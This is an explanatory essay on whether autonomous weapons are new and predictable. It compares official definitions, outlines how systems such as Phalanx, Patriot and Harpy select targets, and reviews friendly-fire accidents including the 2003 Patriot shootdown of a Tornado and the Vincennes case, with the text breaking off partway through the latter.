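# Are autonomous weapons predictable, and are they new?

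## What the two sides disagree about

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. The person who activates it decides roughly where, when and against what kind of object it will operate, but does not approve each attack. The weapon compares its sensor data with a target profile, a stored pattern such as a radar signal, the shape of a vehicle, or a speed and heading, and attacks when the two match. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus.

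Much of the disagreement is about two claims. One is that autonomous weapons have been in service for decades, so the alarm about them comes late. The other is that they behave predictably enough for a commander to use them lawfully. People who make the first claim often make the second too, and it is easy to infer one from the other. But whether a weapon is old or new, what it will do and to whom may be easy or hard to foresee.

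| | Predictable in use | Unpredictable in use |
|---|---|---|
| In service for decades | A ship's automatic gun firing at missiles over an empty sea | A land mine still live years after the fighting has moved on |
| New | A new anti-tank munition with a narrow radar profile, released over a column of tanks in a desert | A weapon whose software goes on learning after launch |

These are easy cases, and most real weapons fall between them. Age does matter to predictability in one way, because a weapon's long service record can be used to estimate how often it fails. But the record covers only the conditions in which the weapon served, and a newer design may share little with the old one beyond the label.

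### Definitions that decide the answer

The US Department of Defense, in a directive it updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, this is the most commonly cited definition, although none is universally accepted. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, has a similar definition from 2016, which covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets, and attacking includes neutralising, damaging and destroying them.

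Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and note that it is used on both sides of the debate, by the Pentagon and by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against the weapons. It doesn't require artificial intelligence, and even a purely mechanical device can meet it. Land mines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, all qualify. Lundgren and Wood find the standard view too broad for most purposes. Read literally, it includes military attack dogs and a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. They make two small changes, restricting the term to "machine-based" weapons and adding "if properly functioning", so that a broken weapon still counts.

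Other definitions are much stricter. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official ones, of which the British one stands out. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The same document said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Article 36, an advocacy group, objected that such a statement could look progressive while leaving Britain free to build weapons with ever more autonomy. A 2022 doctrine publication softened the definition and kept a similar denial for armed aircraft. Taddeo and Blanchard judged in 2022 that no AI system understood intent in the required sense or was likely to. Software that acts on loosely worded instructions has since become common,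 so the 2017 definition may exclude fewer systems than its drafters expected.

Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition, as the automatic gun that most navies mount against incoming missiles shows. Its radar searches the sky, and the gun fires at an object whose speed and heading fit the profile of a missile, while a sailor stands ready to switch it off. Under the American and ICRC definitions, the gun is an autonomous weapon, and such weapons have existed for decades. The British definition of 2017 excludes the gun because the gun does not understand anyone's intent. France defined lethal autonomous weapons by a total absence of human supervision, which the sailor provides, and stated in 2016 that such weapons "do not currently exist". In 2017 Norway excluded highly automatic weapons already in use on the grounds that they operate within tight limits of space and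 time.

So someone who says autonomous weapons are old and someone who says none exist may agree about every gun and missile in service and disagree only about the definition. Once they settle on a definition, they may still disagree about whether recent weapons differ from the ship's gun in ways that matter, such as how they recognise targets, how large an area they search and how long they operate without a person's attention.

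A definition can also settle the predictability question in advance. NATO separates automated systems, which follow fixed rules to "a predictable outcome", from autonomous ones, whose course of action is "potentially unpredictable". Under these definitions, a predictable autonomous weapon is almost a contradiction. Lundgren and Wood see a similar problem in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which covers an artificial agent that changes its internal states to reach a goal and may also change the rules by which it does so. They argue that if learning in the field is part of the definition, no autonomous weapon could pass a proper legal review. They somewhat overstate the problem, since the word "may" makes changing the rules optional. But their underlying point is sound, and it favours the select-and-engage wording, which leaves open how predictable a weapon is.

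### What a person can still do after activation

In semi-autonomous operation, the machine waits for approval of each attack. In supervised operation, it acts unless a person stops it. In fully autonomous operation, no person can intervene in time, perhaps because the radio link is lost or the engagement lasts only seconds. Writers often describe these modes as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

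The American definition explicitly includes supervised weapons, so a weapon can count as autonomous if it attacks without a human's approval, even when a human can stop it. The Netherlands' 2017 definition covers only weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch. It therefore excludes the supervised ship's gun but includes a homing missile that accepts no further commands.

These are ways of operating a weapon, and one weapon may allow several, depending on the mode its crew selects. Supervision can also lapse without a change of mode. An officer who has a stop button but only three seconds to understand the situation isn't really supervising the weapon. Lundgren and Wood stress that autonomy also varies by function. A drone may find its own way to an area and follow a vehicle there, yet wait for permission to fire.

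### Reliability and three senses of predictability

Reliability is how often a system does its specified task under specified conditions. Engineers measure it by repeating the task, for example by firing at a hundred target drones and counting the hits. The hit rate holds for those drones in that weather, and for similar cases.

A reliable weapon can still do things nobody wanted. Suppose an anti-tank weapon strikes every vehicle that matches its acoustic profile. If a bulldozer sounds enough like a tank, the weapon will strike it just as reliably. Conversely, a shell that fails to explode one time in ten is unreliable, but a gunner who knows the rate can allow for it.

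Predictability is the more slippery word, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) devoted a study to it. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, asked what it means to call a military AI system predictable and how much predictability a given use requires. In the accompanying press release, UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the institute complained of "significant ambiguity" about the term. Much of the ambiguity goes away once one separates three senses:

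- Technical predictability is how well one can foresee what the system itself will do with a given input.
- Operational predictability is how well one can foresee the conditions the system will meet in use, such as who will be in the area, what fog will do to the sensor and whether the enemy will try to fool it.
- Predictability of outcomes is how well one can foresee the effects of a use. It depends on both the system and its surroundings.

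A land mine shows how the three can differ. An anti-personnel mine with a pressure fuse has about the simplest target profile possible, since it explodes when enough weight presses on its plate. Its technical predictability is close to perfect, and an engineer can explain every step from the pressure to the explosion. But the person who lays it cannot foresee who will walk there next month, let alone in ten years. Landmine Monitor (2021), the annual survey of mines and their casualties, notes that whoever triggers the mine becomes its victim, "whether a child or a soldier".

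The mine is evidence against the common assumption that machine learning is what makes a weapon unpredictable and that a simple trigger is therefore safe. It also shows how a commander can make a weapon more predictable without changing it, by limiting where and for how long it operates. The ship's gun also has a simple trigger. Little besides a missile could set it off over an empty sea, but passing aircraft might do so near a busy airport. Such limits cannot make a weapon technically predictable, and a commander cannot know what to keep out of its way if nobody knows which inputs it will misread.

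### The case for continuity

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology who co-wrote the definitional paper, argues that the weapons are familiar and their behaviour foreseeable. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) applies the select-and-engage definition literally, so that it covers the navies' close-in guns, anti-radiation missiles, certain anti-armour weapons and many loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they strike. He argues that users can foresee what these weapons will attack because each searches for a known signature. As long as the weapon is reliable, even its mistakes will be "fairly predictable". A commander who sends an anti-tank weapon into a district full of construction machinery knows which machines are at risk. Wood extends the point to people with an imagined armed drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone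 receivers for pistols, a flaw its user knows about before launch. On his account, the machine carries out a process that a person started, much as a shell follows its trajectory, without deciding anything itself, and that person remains responsible. Since the law judges attacks rather than weapons, he concludes that a system's limitations rule out particular uses of it but do not justify a blanket ban. In a companion article, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) argues that people can keep control of autonomous systems when they use them as extensions of their own will.

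### The contrary worry

The ICRC shares Wood's definition and accepts that such weapons are already in use, but it draws a different conclusion. Its 2021 position starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, because something in the surroundings triggers it. This is as true of a mine as of a drone with a neural network, so the long history of such weapons is little reassurance. The ICRC is more concerned when a weapon is used over a larger area or for longer, or when its software is more complex. It asked states to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

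Wendell Wallach, a scholar of technology ethics, set out the engineering concern for the CCW's member states in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). He conceded that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and called a weapon predictable to the degree that it behaves as expected within its task limits and yields the intended result. Tests and field experience could establish the reliability of older automated weapons, but he argued that they no longer suffice for machines with some capacity to learn. Such machines are complex adaptive systems, which occasionally behave in ways that are hard or impossible to explain, and only exhaustive testing would reveal this behaviour. Yet every software fix or new feature can change how the system acts elsewhere, so testing has to begin again. Wallach thought no military could afford to keep repeating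 the tests for a system under continual upgrade, and he called retesting impossible for one that learns constantly. Greater accuracy at particular tasks could therefore come with less predictability overall.

The larger the weapon, the less uncertainty he would tolerate. He cited the usual formula for risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. The same small chance of misbehaviour therefore matters much more in a system that can launch a ballistic missile than in one that fires a machine gun. He asked for a broad prohibition, with perhaps a few exceptions.

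Later writers have stated the worry more strongly. In a UNIDIR announcement of another report, Holland Michel described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", nearly the opposite of Wood's "fairly predictable". Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects weapons with AI to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until some situation exposes them. She considers generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, highly unsuitable for weapons.

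The two sides nearly agree about weapons that can rewrite their own programs. Lundgren and Wood hold that fielding one would be illegal, since nobody could test it adequately or foresee its effects, and they think a ban in advance is worthwhile. Wallach called deploying such a system foolhardy. The two sides disagree about weapons that recognise targets with software trained on data, where the software stays fixed during a mission and engineers update it between missions. Wood treats the errors of such a weapon as known limitations, to be weighed like the blast of a bomb. Wallach expects errors that nobody has listed. Wood's example is an imagined drone whose errors are all known, including those involving mops and telephones. How often testers can list all the errors of a real weapon is a question of fact, which a definition can't settle.

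## Autonomous weapons in service since the 1970s

A weapon's service record is the obvious place to look for facts about its errors. Several well-known autonomous weapons were designed in the 1970s but entered service later, although people who think the alarm about such weapons comes late often describe them as standard equipment since that decade. The US Navy developed Phalanx, its automatic ship's gun, during the 1970s but first put it into service in 1980. CAPTOR, an American sea mine that releases a torpedo, entered service in 1979. Aegis, which controls a warship's radar and missiles, entered service in 1983, and the US Army fielded Patriot, a land-based missile battery, in the mid-1980s. Israel's Harpy, a munition that hunts for radars, entered service around 1990, and the British anti-tank missile Brimstone in 2005.

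Some of the ideas are much older than the 1970s. Homing torpedoes, which steer towards the noise of a ship, date from the Second World War, as does the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) trace the Mark 56 to two American laboratories. The oldest automatic air defence system still in use when they wrote was the S-75, a Soviet missile from 1957. Software that recognises targets by comparing sensor data with stored signatures was new in the 1970s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it still worked on the same principle four decades later.

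### Inside the Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radars on the same mount. It fires at missiles that have got past all the ship's other defences. In automatic mode it goes through five steps.

1. Search. A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up echoes from objects around the ship.
2. Track. A second radar follows one object and measures its distance, direction and speed again and again, so that the computer can predict its path.
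3. Judge the threat. The computer applies three tests: whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit. The crew can adjust the limits.
4. Fire. If the object passes all three tests, the gun fires without waiting for approval. When several objects pass, guns of this kind generally take the most imminent threat first.
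5. Correct the aim. The radar follows the outgoing bullets as well as the missile. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the barrels to close it.

These steps test only how the object moves, not what it is, so a friendly aircraft flying straight at the ship at the right speed would also pass them. Many larger air defence systems send a coded radio query to approaching aircraft, but Boulanin and Verbruggen note that close-in guns rarely have this feature. The crew therefore has to know what is flying nearby and when to leave the gun switched off.

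Navies accept that risk because they have so little time to react. Because the Earth curves, a ship's radar 16 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying 4 metres above the waves until it comes over the horizon, about 25 kilometres away. That distance comes from a common approximation, 4.12 × (√16 + √4), with heights in metres and the result in kilometres. At 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 36 seconds.

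Suppose the gun's own radar picks up the missile at 7 kilometres and its bullets are effective from 2 kilometres inwards. (These are illustrative round figures, not the Navy's.) Bullets that average 1,000 metres a second take two seconds to travel 2 kilometres. The missile flies 1.4 kilometres in that time, so the gun must open fire when the missile is 3.4 kilometres away to hit it at 2 kilometres. If the gun destroys the missile within half a kilometre of the ship, the wreckage may still hit the ship. The last column gives the same sequence for a slower missile, at 300 metres a second.

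| Event | Distance of the fast missile | Seconds to impact, fast missile | Seconds to impact, slower missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile comes over the horizon | 25 km | 36 | 83 |
| Gun's radar detects it | 7 km | 10 | 23 |
| Gun must open fire | 3.4 km (2.6 km for the slower missile) | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| First bullets reach it | 2 km | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Wreckage may hit the ship anyway | 0.5 km | 0.7 | 1.7 |

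The gun has about five seconds between detecting the fast missile and opening fire, then about two seconds to hit it. A sailor could perhaps press a button within those five seconds but could hardly check anything first. For comparison, Rapier, Britain's main air defence missile when Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote, takes six seconds from detection to launch. The slower missile leaves the gun about 15 seconds, which is enough for a person to approve one shot, though probably not several if missiles arrive together.

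A sailor supervising the gun has equally little time to stop a mistaken shot, so the most important human decision is the earlier one to put the gun in automatic mode.

Tanks have even less time. Several armies fit them with active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and shoot it down just before it hits. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system reacting in 0.3 seconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, while a system reacting in 0.0005 seconds could stop one fired from 10 metres. Nobody can approve or veto a shot that quickly, although the crew can switch the system off.

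### Mines, missile batteries and munitions that search

Aegis and Patriot defend a much larger area than Phalanx, so their operators have more time but also more traffic to sort out. Paul Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, described their modes in a 2014 article for Just Security. In one mode, an operator approves each launch. In another, meant for wartime, the system fires at whatever meets its set parameters unless someone stops it. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Aegis crews keep the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. On Patriot, the mode depends on the threat and how close it is.

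Operators of such systems generally enter the flight paths of airliners and friendly military aircraft and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. A correct reply to the coded radio query also identifies a friend, but silence may come from an enemy or from a friend with a faulty transponder. Scharre warned that operators may not realise a system is malfunctioning until it has fired at the wrong thing, and by then they can only prevent the next shot. Both Aegis and Patriot have been involved in fatal accidents.

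The CAPTOR mine sat in deep water and listened for submarines. When a sound matched its target profile, a capsule released a torpedo that homed in on the source. The United States has retired CAPTOR, but in 2014 Russia and China still had a mine of this type, the PMK-2. Scharre thinks debates about autonomous weapons are right to leave out most mines, because a mine is simple and the person who laid it knows where it is. This reason covers only technical predictability. He makes an exception for mines like CAPTOR because the torpedo goes after a target that no person has picked.

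A Harpy's crew programs a route or a set of coordinates and launches the munition towards an area where they expect enemy radars. On arrival, the Harpy switches on a seeker that detects radar transmissions. The munition circles the area and dives into a transmitter that fits its criteria. The crew knows what type of object the Harpy will attack but not which one. The original version has no way for a person to approve the attack. A later version, Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours and is programmed to move on to secondary targets if it can't find its preferred ones.

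Harpy is technically similar to an ordinary anti-radiation missile, and Scharre notes that the two seekers may work in the same way. But a pilot who fires the ordinary missile knows which radar it is aimed at, while Harpy's crew knows only the region it will search.

Brimstone also searches for targets, usually over a much smaller area. Before launch, the operator sets the area and has to judge whether civilians or friendly troops are in it. The missile flies there and scans the ground with a high-resolution radar for echoes that match an armoured vehicle. It reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Several missiles fired together can divide the targets among themselves. A newer version, Dual-Mode Brimstone, also lets an operator guide it with a laser, but when the laser isn't used, nobody approves its choice of vehicle.

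### What the inventories count

Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled their inventory from open sources. By April 2017 it listed 381 systems, in service or under development in twelve countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The inventory covers military systems with any autonomous function, so it includes unarmed robots and machines whose only autonomous function is navigation.

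Of the 381 systems, 154 used autonomy for some part of targeting. In 50 of these, the software finds or tracks targets and a person decides whether to attack. Another 49 can attack without a person's direct involvement. A further 31 help a person decide, but open sources do not show whether they can also fire by themselves. The remaining 24 are surveillance systems, 23 of which are definitely unarmed. Therefore, between 49 and 80 systems, or 13 to 21 per cent of the inventory, can attack on their own.

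Those figures leave out most guided munitions because the authors judged that mapping them would require a separate study. They also doubted that most such munitions count as autonomous, since a person assigns the target in advance. They therefore discuss Brimstone without counting it. They refer readers to a 2016 dataset by Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, which covers the autonomous functions of many guided munitions. The two inventories use different inclusion criteria, so their totals can't simply be added, and the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

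Boulanin and Verbruggen also found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, and 63 of these had more than one type. Their map's label covers both "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems, so some of the 89 may have only systems that wait for approval. Even so, the figure supports calling automatic defences against aircraft and missiles "standard".

The word fits other kinds of weapon much less well. Ten countries had developed or bought vehicles with active protection systems. The authors listed 17 models of these systems, but only seven were in use, and armies had never formally acquired six of the others. They found three models of robotic sentry gun. Most loitering munitions were remotely controlled, and only four in service, all Israeli, could find and attack a target entirely by themselves.

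Germany, Britain and the United States also began work on loitering weapons that would attack without approval, but abandoned them during development. They did so partly because of cost and technical trouble, and partly because they were uneasy about letting the weapons choose their targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. That reluctance would be hard to explain if autonomous attack had been routine since the 1970s. Armed forces seem to have accepted autonomous attack for defence against missiles but hesitated to use it in weapons that search for targets.

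A count of models is very little help in judging performance. A gun on hundreds of ships counts once, and so does a prototype that never left the test range. Estimating an error rate would require knowing how many hours each system ran in automatic mode, what passed through its area in that time, and how often it wrongly fired or held fire. Armed forces seldom publish such figures. Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little information to make a detailed comparison of even the rules crews follow when using automatic air defences.

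A weapon that can select its own targets may still be used in combat under human control. Azerbaijan fired the Harop, a successor to Harpy, at six Armenian targets in April 2016, but an operator reportedly controlled each attack. Those attacks provide some evidence about the airframe and warhead, but none about how well the Harop selects targets on its own.

If crews had let a system fire automatically on 100 occasions without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, by the standard statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. That limit would hold only for similar conditions. The inventory also predates most of the autonomous drones that both sides have used in Ukraine, so it cannot be used to determine how common such weapons are today.

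### Why the older weapons were easier to foresee

If the counts say little about performance, the case for predictability has to rest on how the weapons work and how crews use them.

| Weapon | What sets it off | Where it searches | How long it stays active | What a person can do after activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Speed and path of an approaching object | Close to the ship | While the crew expects an attack | Switch it off |
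| Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode | Mainly the speed and path of an aircraft or missile | A wide area around the ship or battery | While the crew expects an attack | Stop further launches |
| CAPTOR | Sound of a submarine | Water around its mooring | Months | Nothing |
| Harpy | Radar transmissions | A programmed area, which may be large | Hours | Nothing, in the original version |
| Brimstone | Radar echo of an armoured vehicle | A programmed area of ground | The length of a missile's flight | Nothing, unless guiding it by laser |

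All of them have narrow target profiles, and their software cannot learn new ones after launch. An engineer who has the profile can predict much of what else might match it. But Boulanin and Verbruggen report that target recognition software works reliably in good weather against a plain background, and that false detections rise significantly when the weather worsens or the background becomes cluttered. The sea and the sky are plainer backgrounds than almost any land, which is one reason so many of the early systems were naval or anti-aircraft weapons.

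The profiles also describe objects rather than people, a point Wood emphasises. He argues that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners, that no civilian ships resemble warships, and that anything a missile defence system shoots at is hostile by definition. The claim about warships is reasonable for large surface combatants, but the claim about aircraft is weaker. An airliner cruises at roughly 250 metres a second and many anti-ship missiles fly at about 300, so speed alone separates them poorly and the system must also use height and heading. An incoming missile is certainly hostile, but a missile defence system must first correctly identify the object as a missile. Wood accepts that an anti-radiation missile may home in on a civilian radar station.

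Sentry guns are the exception, since they look for people. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, they rely chiefly on heat and movement, and none can tell a soldier from a civilian. One South Korean model could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. The maker of another, the Super aEgis II, originally designed it to detect, warn and shoot without human involvement. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The company says every customer uses that mode.

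Where a weapon operates matters as much as its profile. At sea, Phalanx can fire at small fast boats as well as missiles. Its land-based version, Centurion, uses much the same gun but has a narrower profile. It can engage only incoming projectiles, apparently because land is more crowded, which makes stray fire and mistaken targets more dangerous.

Short activation and trained crews also help. A crew that switches a gun to automatic only for the duration of an attack knows roughly what is in the area, and that knowledge has little time to go out of date. Scharre describes a similar practice among fighter pilots firing missiles that find their targets only after launch. The pilots plan the shot so that when the missile's seeker switches on, the only aircraft in its view are those they mean to hit. The missile can't distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones, so the pilots have to keep friendly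 aircraft out of its view.

CAPTOR and Harpy lack several of these advantages. Both remain active for a long time with nobody watching, and Harpy may also search a large area. Their predictability depends almost entirely on their target profiles and on how few civilian objects make the same sounds or emit the same signals as their targets. Phalanx's safety is poor evidence about Harpy because it depends on limits that Harpy doesn't have.

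### Degree or kind

Wood argues that autonomy alone cannot make a weapon unlawful or uncontrollable, because close-in guns, homing torpedoes and anti-radiation missiles already select and engage targets by themselves, and armed forces have used them lawfully for decades. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof had argued in 2015, in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, that such weapons were already in service.

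The long service of autonomous weapons is an effective reply to the blanket objection that no machine may ever select a target, because anyone who holds that view has to explain what is wrong with a gun that shoots down missiles. It does not show that newer weapons are predictable, and Wood does not quite claim that it does. He asks whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission, and long experience with a different system in a different place is only of limited help in answering that.

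The usual reply is that the older weapons were an early stage of a development and were acceptable because of their limits. Human Rights Watch took this view in 2012, when it treated existing automatic defences as precursors to the weapons it wanted banned. Scharre argued that many proposals for "meaningful human control" would rule out homing munitions that nobody objects to, and so miss what is new. In his view, the important change comes when a weapon searches a wide area for targets that nobody has identified, as Harpy does.

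Simple arithmetic supports his concern with area and time. If things that happen to fit a weapon's profile turn up at a steady rate across a region, a weapon that searches ten times the area for ten times as long will meet about a hundred times as many of them, with no change in its software. The real number depends on how the weapon searches, and a munition that destroys itself can make only one wrong attack. But the operator's knowledge also gets worse as the hours pass. Even if this is a difference of degree, it is large enough that a good record near a ship is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a long search over land.

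*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) illustrates the same problem by comparing four ways to attack a radar. Two are real weapons, an ordinary anti-radiation missile and Harpy. The other two are imaginary drones that return to base after attacking, only one of which needs approval for each strike. All four could use the same sensor and software, but according to Scharre, the damage a faulty weapon can do depends on how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how soon a person can step in. A drone that carries several missiles and needs no approval could therefore repeat a mistake that Harpy can make only once.

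A change in how a weapon recognises its target also affects technical predictability. An engineer can inspect a stored template to see what counts as a match, but with trained software people have to infer this from the training data and from tests. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found machine learning in target recognition only in experiments. Companies now advertise it in missiles and drones. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, which can reportedly lock on to fixed targets in an emergency with software trained on more than 800,000 image frames. They calculate that this would amount to little more than nine hours of footage at ordinary film speed, and doubt whether that is enough. Running time is a crude measure, however, because a system learns more from varied still pictures than from consecutive frames of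 one scene.

In the same article, Wood and his co-authors repeat that autonomous weapons have existed for decades, but they concede that the early ones were comparatively simple and constrained, and that AI makes longer and more open-ended missions possible. They expect these missions to bring significant risks, whose severity will depend on how each system is designed and used. Scharre's view of complexity is similar. He thinks complex systems may behave as expected under most conditions, so it is a mistake to call them simply unpredictable. But operators become less sure of the conditions under which the systems will fail.

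Despite this agreement, Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and the same report lists Harpy as fully autonomous. Two years earlier he had named both Harpy and the torpedo mine as lethal weapons that choose their own targets. He also knew about the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot, but classed them as supervised autonomy with a narrow defensive use. His sentence is too sweeping under the American definition, which includes such supervised weapons. It makes sense as a remark about offensive weapons that roam and choose their own targets, which were rare.

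The rest of the explanation is that Wood and Scharre use the word "select" differently. Wood counts an anti-radiation missile as selecting its target because it finds and locks on to a signal by itself. Scharre calls the same missile semi-autonomous because a person has already chosen which radar to attack.

Scharre accepts that, on his reading, a weapon's classification can depend on how it is used. The American sensor fuzed weapon scatters small munitions that detect and fire at hot vehicles below. Scharre classes it as semi-autonomous when a pilot releases it over a column of tanks the pilot has seen, since a person chose the group. If the pilot released the same weapon blindly over an area, it would be selecting its own targets. This difference does not appear in an inventory of hardware, but it greatly affects how well anyone can foresee the outcome.

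Harpy counts as autonomous on either reading, but the two sides describe it differently. Wood and colleagues place it among weapons with limited autonomy, which work within parameters set by people and do not roam "vast unbounded areas". Scharre singles it out because it searches widely. Both descriptions are accurate, since its operators set a boundary that may enclose a large area. Whether they can foresee what it will hit depends on how much they know about the radars inside that boundary, including any civilian ones, and on whether that knowledge is still accurate several hours after launch.

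## Accidents with automatic air defences

Inquiries into wrongful shots give the most detailed public evidence of how automatic weapons and their crews fail. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) defines an accident as a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm. It lists poor training, misplaced trust in the machine, coding errors and hacking among the possible causes. The definition applies whether a person or the machine fired the weapon, and a person fired it in most of the best-known accidents with air defences.

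### A Tornado taken for a missile

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, describes how it happened step by step.

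1. Descent. The Tornado, the second of a pair, began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base from about 18,000 feet. It kept to the published speed and height for returning aircraft.
2. Track. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the aircraft.
3. Classification. The Patriot computer compared the flight path with its stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like Patriot's own. The criteria covered the many such missiles made around the world, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them. A symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
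4. Query. The battery sent its coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Its equipment for the encrypted code was working, but no reply came. The Tornado's IFF probably had a power failure, which the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
5. Decision. The crew had about a minute. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their rules allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.
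6. Shot. The crew launched a missile. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Board wrote that the battery was "operating autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from its headquarters. The computer supplied a wrong classification, and people acting within their rules fired on the basis of it.

The Board named the broad criteria as a contributory factor, along with the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the faulty IFF, the missing codes and the routes planned for returning aircraft. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The misclassification was quite predictable in the technical sense, because an engineer who knew the criteria could have worked out that a fast jet descending towards a battery without answering its query might match them.

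### Why the crew trusted the screen

The Board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traced this trust in the system through the weapon's history. The Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, began the study after a general complained of the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automatic system and accept its recommendations without checking them.

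According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had indicated that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully correct this in later upgrades, and training and crew procedures did not cover the problem. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made it seem less urgent. Meanwhile, successive upgrades had turned the operators into supervisors of a largely automatic system. The Army still trained them mostly through routine drills and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its own inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

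Hawley's account complicates Wood's argument that a commander can allow for a weapon's known limitations. The testers had evidence that Patriot misclassified objects it was tracking, but nobody had prepared the crew in Kuwait to allow for this. The people who build and test a weapon can predict errors that still surprise its users.

Eleven days after the Tornado, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft may have produced a "ghost" missile track. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the crew had kept their launchers on standby until headquarters told them to make the launchers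 ready. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Misclassification was especially dangerous because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a low error rate could make a large share of the alarms false. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the campaign and only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would be friendly aircraft.

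The panel concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

### Correct data aboard USS Vincennes

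In the deadliest case in the American record, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner bound for Dubai, over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Investigators used tapes from the ship's Aegis system to reconstruct the flight second by second. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the ship's crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

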